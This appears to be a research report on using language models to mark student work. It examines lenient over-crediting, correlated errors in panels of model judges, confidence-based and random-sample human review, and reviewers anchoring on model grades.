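Moderation often starts with a second marker reading a sample of the scripts, usually the fails, the top marks and a spread of the rest. If the first marker has been too generous, the examiners re-mark or rescale all the scripts. Double marking takes more work, because two people mark every script, ideally without seeing each other's marks. They then settle any differences or ask a third marker. Examiners also reread scripts close to a grade boundary, where a mark or two changes the result.

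All of this can work with a model as first marker, but the sample for review has to include plenty of ordinary passes. A lenient model's worst mistakes are flawed answers that it passed comfortably, so a sample of fails and borderline answers would miss them. Rescaling is also less useful, because a model that gives marks too close to the middle needs different corrections for weak and strong work.

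Running the same model twice is not double marking, because a model that marks consistently will repeat most of its mistakes on the second run. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, from the Cambridge-led project that also produced the three-university essay study, reports that when the models re-marked 100 essays over five days, Gemini 3 Flash gave identical marks 99% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 98% and GPT-5.4 84%.

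Under England's current rules, a model can't be the sole or primary marker for regulated qualifications such as GCSEs and A levels, according to *Principles of AI use in marking* (Williamson, 2026), a working paper for the exams regulator Ofqual. The paper still considers how people might supervise a model that marked first. They could second-mark all or some of the answers, or experts could monitor only the statistics of the marks. Experts who saw only the statistics could easily miss over-crediting, because a model's pass rate can look right when its wrong passes and wrong failures cancel out.

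### Panels of models

Suppose three judges each accept 40% of flawed answers, and an answer passes if at least two of them accept it. If the judges' mistakes are independent, the share of flawed answers that pass is:

3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 35.2%

If all three judges always accept the same flawed answers, the share stays at 40%, and the second and third judges add nothing.

Yang and colleagues use a beta-binomial model for the cases in between. It assumes that each answer has its own probability of misleading the judge. A subtle flaw might get past the judge 95% of the time and an obvious one 5% of the time. Votes on the same answer share this probability, so they tend to go wrong together. The probabilities follow a beta distribution, whose shape depends on the average p and on the correlation between the judges' errors, ρ:

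α = p × s and β = (1 − p) × s, where s = 1/ρ − 1

In their audit, p is a judge's accuracy. The same calculation works for over-crediting if p is the false-accept rate. For three judges:

share accepted by all three = α(α + 1)(α + 2) / [s(s + 1)(s + 2)]

share accepted by exactly two = 3α(α + 1)β / [s(s + 1)(s + 2)]

With p = 0.4 and ρ = 0.7, s is 0.429, α is 0.171 and β is 0.257. All three judges accept 29.3% of the flawed answers and exactly two accept another 10.4%, so a majority vote accepts 39.7%.

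| Correlation between errors (ρ) | Flawed answers that pass if two of three must accept | Flawed answers that pass if all three must accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 35.2% | 6.4% |
| 0.3 | 38.2% | 15.7% |
| 0.7 | 39.7% | 29.3% |
| 1 (identical) | 40% | 40% |

Adding judges doesn't solve over-crediting. A majority vote of 15 independent judges would still pass about 21% of the flawed answers, and if the judges' verdicts had a correlation of 0.7, even an unlimited number of judges would pass more than 39%.

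Yang and colleagues measured high correlations when they ran one judge several times on LLMBar, the set of misleading answer pairs, and took a majority vote. The correlation was 0.944 to 0.972 for the Qwen3 models and 0.664 to 0.706 for the MiniMax models. Predictions of the panels' accuracy that assumed independence were typically off by 7.8 percentage points, while the beta-binomial predictions were off by 0.8. The beta-binomial predictions fit well partly because the researchers estimated the correlation from the same votes. Panels of judges from different families also did worse than independence would predict.

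Unlike that audit, which had judges choose between two answers, Grayzel's results on competition proofs show how strongly false acceptances are correlated. If the three inexpensive judges had made mistakes independently, all three would have accepted the same flawed proof 0.5% of the time, but they did so about 7% of the time. The human grades for some of those proofs are debatable.

Majority voting can also make leniency worse. If three independent judges each accept 75% of flawed answers, a majority vote accepts 84% of them. A panel of lenient judges needs a rule under which a few rejections are enough to reject an answer, such as the minority veto in the study of programming feedback, but such a rule will also reject sound answers more often.

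Models from different companies don't necessarily make independent errors. Corsi and colleagues found correlations of 0.74 to 0.78 between the errors of their three essay-marking models, even after controlling for the human mark. Noise in the human marks may explain part of this, since an essay that the human marked too low will look over-marked by every model. Averaging the three models' marks was no more accurate than using the best model, though it protected against choosing the wrong model for a particular university. The models agreed with one another most at Manchester Metropolitan, where they were least accurate, so their agreement was not evidence that a mark was right.

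Letting judges debate doesn't clearly help either. In the audit by Yang and colleagues, debating with a stronger model, GLM-5.1, raised a small Qwen3 judge's accuracy by 24 points to 89.7%. But GLM-5.1 scored 90.0% alone, so the evaluator could have just used that model. The researchers also warn that they can't tell from their records how many debate verdicts were unreadable and replaced by a default.

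Before adding a second judge, an evaluator can check how many flawed answers in the anchor set both judges accept. If each accepts 40% and their mistakes are independent, both should accept about 16%. If both accept 35%, the second judge catches only one in eight of the flawed answers that the first accepts.

### Sending unsure verdicts to a person

A human reviewer is less likely than a second model to share the judge's mistakes, but human review is expensive. One way to reduce it is to accept the judge's confident verdicts and have people review the rest.

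Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues tested this in March 2026 in *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, using seven open models of 4 billion to 120 billion parameters. The models decided whether students' answers met individual rubric items. The answers came from three datasets: long chemistry explanations from RiceChem, short science answers from SciEntsBank and short electronics answers from Beetle.

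The researchers measured confidence in three ways. They asked the model to rate its confidence from 1 to 10, ran it five times to see how often it gave the same verdict, and recorded the probability it assigned to the word "yes" or "no". The self-reported ratings had the lowest average calibration error, at 0.166 on a scale from 0 to 1. The error was 0.229 for repeated runs, which took five times as much compute, and 0.235 for the word probabilities.

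Repeated runs did badly because the models rarely changed their verdicts. All five runs agreed 89.5% of the time, but the models were right only about three quarters of the time. Even if every split vote had been a mistake, more than half of the mistakes would have come from unanimous votes.

The paper describes the effect of model size inconsistently. Its abstract says larger models are substantially better calibrated, while its results section says size improves accuracy more than calibration. Larger models were more accurate on all three datasets, by about 3 points on average. With self-reported confidence, their average calibration error also fell, from 0.197 to 0.142, but most of that gain came from the two sets of short answers. With confidence based on word probabilities, calibration got worse on two of the datasets. The gain in accuracy was therefore more consistent, though not clearly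 larger. An overconfident model also becomes better calibrated if its accuracy rises while its confidence stays the same.

For deciding which verdicts to review, it matters more whether a model is less confident when it is wrong. On this test, the larger models' self-reported confidence had an average area under the curve of about 0.63, where guessing would give 0.5. As a result, even in the best runs, people would have had to review at least 80% of the verdicts to keep errors among the rest below 5%. On the chemistry answers, fewer than 4% of the larger models' verdicts on average could have gone unchecked, even with a 10% error limit.

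The next table shows the trade-off for the lenient judge from the earlier example, which accepts 939 of 1,000 answers, 75 of them flawed. The confidence levels are invented, but they separate right acceptances from wrong ones about as well as those in the study (an area of 0.62). The table assumes the reviewer catches every flaw.

| Accepted answers that a person reviews | Number reviewed | Wrong acceptances caught | Wrong acceptances left |
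|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence below 70% | 32 | 6 | 69 |
| Confidence below 80% | 104 | 18 | 57 |
| Confidence below 90% | 390 | 45 | 30 |
| All | 939 | 75 | 0 |

Reviewing the 104 least confident acceptances catches 18 mistakes, whereas a random 104 would include about 8. Confidence is therefore worth using, but reviewing 390 answers still misses the 30 flawed answers that the judge accepted with at least 90% confidence. If the judge overlooks the false claim about gravity in the astronaut answer, nothing in its assessment lowers its confidence.

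The threshold has to suit the model. In the study, 86% of the self-reported and word-probability scores were above 0.8, so a rule that sent everything below 0.5 to a person would have sent almost nothing. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues recommend basing the threshold on the scores the model gives. For some models, such as the three that marked university essays, confidence is no help at any threshold.

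### Choosing what people should read

Confidence is only one way to choose answers for review.

| Answers sent to a person | What this tends to catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Those with low confidence | Mistakes on answers that the judge finds hard | Flaws that the judge overlooked |
| Those near the pass mark | Small errors that change the result | Weak work that the judge placed well above the pass mark |
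| Those on which judges disagree | Mistakes that only some judges make | Mistakes that all the judges share |
| A random share of accepted work | All kinds of mistake, in proportion to how common they are | Most individual mistakes, because people read only a few answers |

Reviewing grades near the pass mark works badly when a model squeezes marks towards the middle. In the study by Corsi and colleagues, the line fitted to the models' marks puts an essay that deserves 40 at about 54. A person who reread every essay the models had marked between 37 and 43 would probably see very few of those that should fail. It would be better to review the range of marks that the model gave to failing essays in the anchor set, although that range will also contain many sound essays.

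Disagreement has a similar weakness. It would never have flagged the invalid programming comments that got past all 14 judges.

Of the four methods, only the random share gives an unbiased estimate of the false-accept rate. Suppose an examiner picks 150 of the 939 accepted answers at random and finds that 12, or 8%, are flawed. Every accepted answer had the same chance of selection, so the examiner can estimate that about 8% of all 939, or 75, are flawed. The examiner also reads all 61 rejected answers and finds 25 flawed ones. The judge therefore accepted an estimated 75 of 100 flawed answers, a false-accept rate of 75%, with a 95% interval of about 64% to 83%.

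The same calculation gives too high an estimate when applied to the 104 least confident acceptances. Of those, 18 (17%) are flawed, which would put the total for the whole pile at about 163, more than twice the real number. Counting only the 18 would give too low a number. Answers near the pass mark or with split votes are also unrepresentative, and the examiner can't tell how unrepresentative they are without reading some of the others.

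It makes sense for reviewers to spend most of their time on the answers most likely to be wrong and the rest on a random sample. They will find fewer mistakes per hour in the random sample, but it lets them estimate how many the targeted review is missing.

### Models as the second marker

The Cambridge-led team recommends the reverse arrangement, in which a person marks and a model checks. The University of Cambridge announcement describes the model as a "second pair of eyes" and says a human should always set the final mark. In what OpRaise calls quality assurance, the model marks each essay separately, and a large gap between the two marks leads to another human review. The project's advisory board wanted people to interpret these gaps, not to have the model's mark override the human one. OpRaise also suggests using models to sort essays by difficulty or to expand a marker's brief comments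 into fuller feedback. It would accept a model as the primary marker, with some human review, only once the models improve.

William Kay, who co-wrote the Cardiff study, took a similar view in Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans*, saying that universities shouldn't rely on language models to grade extended written work.

Having a human mark first helps guard against over-crediting, because the model's generous mark never becomes the student's grade by default. The model also needs less accuracy to check a human's mark than to mark alone. But OpRaise itself says that the models matched human degree classes too rarely for any use in marking, which is hard to reconcile with recommending them as a check.

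The size of the gap between the human and model marks is also a poor guide to which human marks are wrong. Because the models squeeze marks towards the middle, a rule that flagged every gap of more than 10 marks would pick out many of the best and worst essays even if their human marks were right. At Manchester Metropolitan, Firsts made up 26% of the test essays, and the models' combined marks for them were 13.8 points too low on average. A more useful rule would compare each gap with the usual gap for essays with the same human mark. If the model normally gives 57 to essays with a human mark of 45, a 68 might justify another review but a 57 would not.

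The reviewer shouldn't settle a disagreement by averaging the two marks. If the human gives a weak essay 45 and the model gives it 57, an average of 51 keeps half of the model's inflation in the final grade.

A second model should not replace the human reviewer either. Corsi and colleagues warn that using one model to check another's marks may reinforce the bias towards middle marks, because the models share it.

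### Whether reviewers correct lenient grades

All these arrangements depend on reviewers correcting grades that are too high. But reviewers may anchor on the model's grade, staying too close to it because they saw it first. A reviewer who would have given the astronaut answer one mark might see the model's four, read its praise for the facts about the orbit, and settle on three.

Williamson cites work suggesting that people may be worse at checking work than at doing it, especially when most of the material is correct and the process lets them skip the thinking that the original task requires. The answers a lenient judge accepts fit this description fairly well. In the running example, 92% of them are sound, so a reviewer who approved everything would usually be right. Williamson also cites a legal argument that if a person approves a model's decisions without checking them, the model is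 still making those decisions.

We found no trial that measured how often reviewers overturn lenient model grades and how often they anchor on them. OpRaise lists markers' deference to model marks as a question for further research. The closest evidence in this report comes from the Open Proof Corpus, where seeing a model's notes on possible errors didn't significantly change how often human graders agreed with that model. But those notes pointed out problems, so a high grade accompanied by praise could have a different effect.

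Accounts from schools and colleges don't settle the question. In *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025), an engineering teacher compares the grading tool to a new teaching assistant and adds, "I still review and make final grading decisions." A teacher can review every grade and still leave most of the generous ones unchanged. FE News' *New findings from Jisc highlight the benefits of a Collaborative Approach* describes year-long pilots at 38 UK colleges and universities, run by Jisc, a technology body for the sector. Participants found it hard to keep a human properly involved, but parallel marking helped, with the person and the model both marking the work.

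A trial would be fairly simple to run. Researchers would collect flawed answers that a model had over-credited and randomly assign reviewers to mark them with or without the model's grade. Suppose the model gives an answer four marks, reviewers who can't see its grade give 1.2 on average, and reviewers who can see it give 2.6. The model's grade has then pulled the reviewers' marks halfway towards its own:

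(2.6 − 1.2) / (4 − 1.2) = 0.5

The trial should also include sound answers that the model marked correctly, because seeing the grade may help reviewers with those. To test whether persuasive comments make anchoring worse, some reviewers could see only the grade and others the grade with the model's comments.

Until someone runs such a trial, it is safer for reviewers to write down their own mark before they see the model's. This is essential for the random sample used to estimate the false-accept rate, because a reviewer who anchors on a generous grade will miss some of the over-credited answers, and the estimate will be too low. An examiner can also mix in a few flawed answers with known grades and count how many the reviewers pass. Exam boards test their markers in a similar way, using scripts that senior examiners have already marked.
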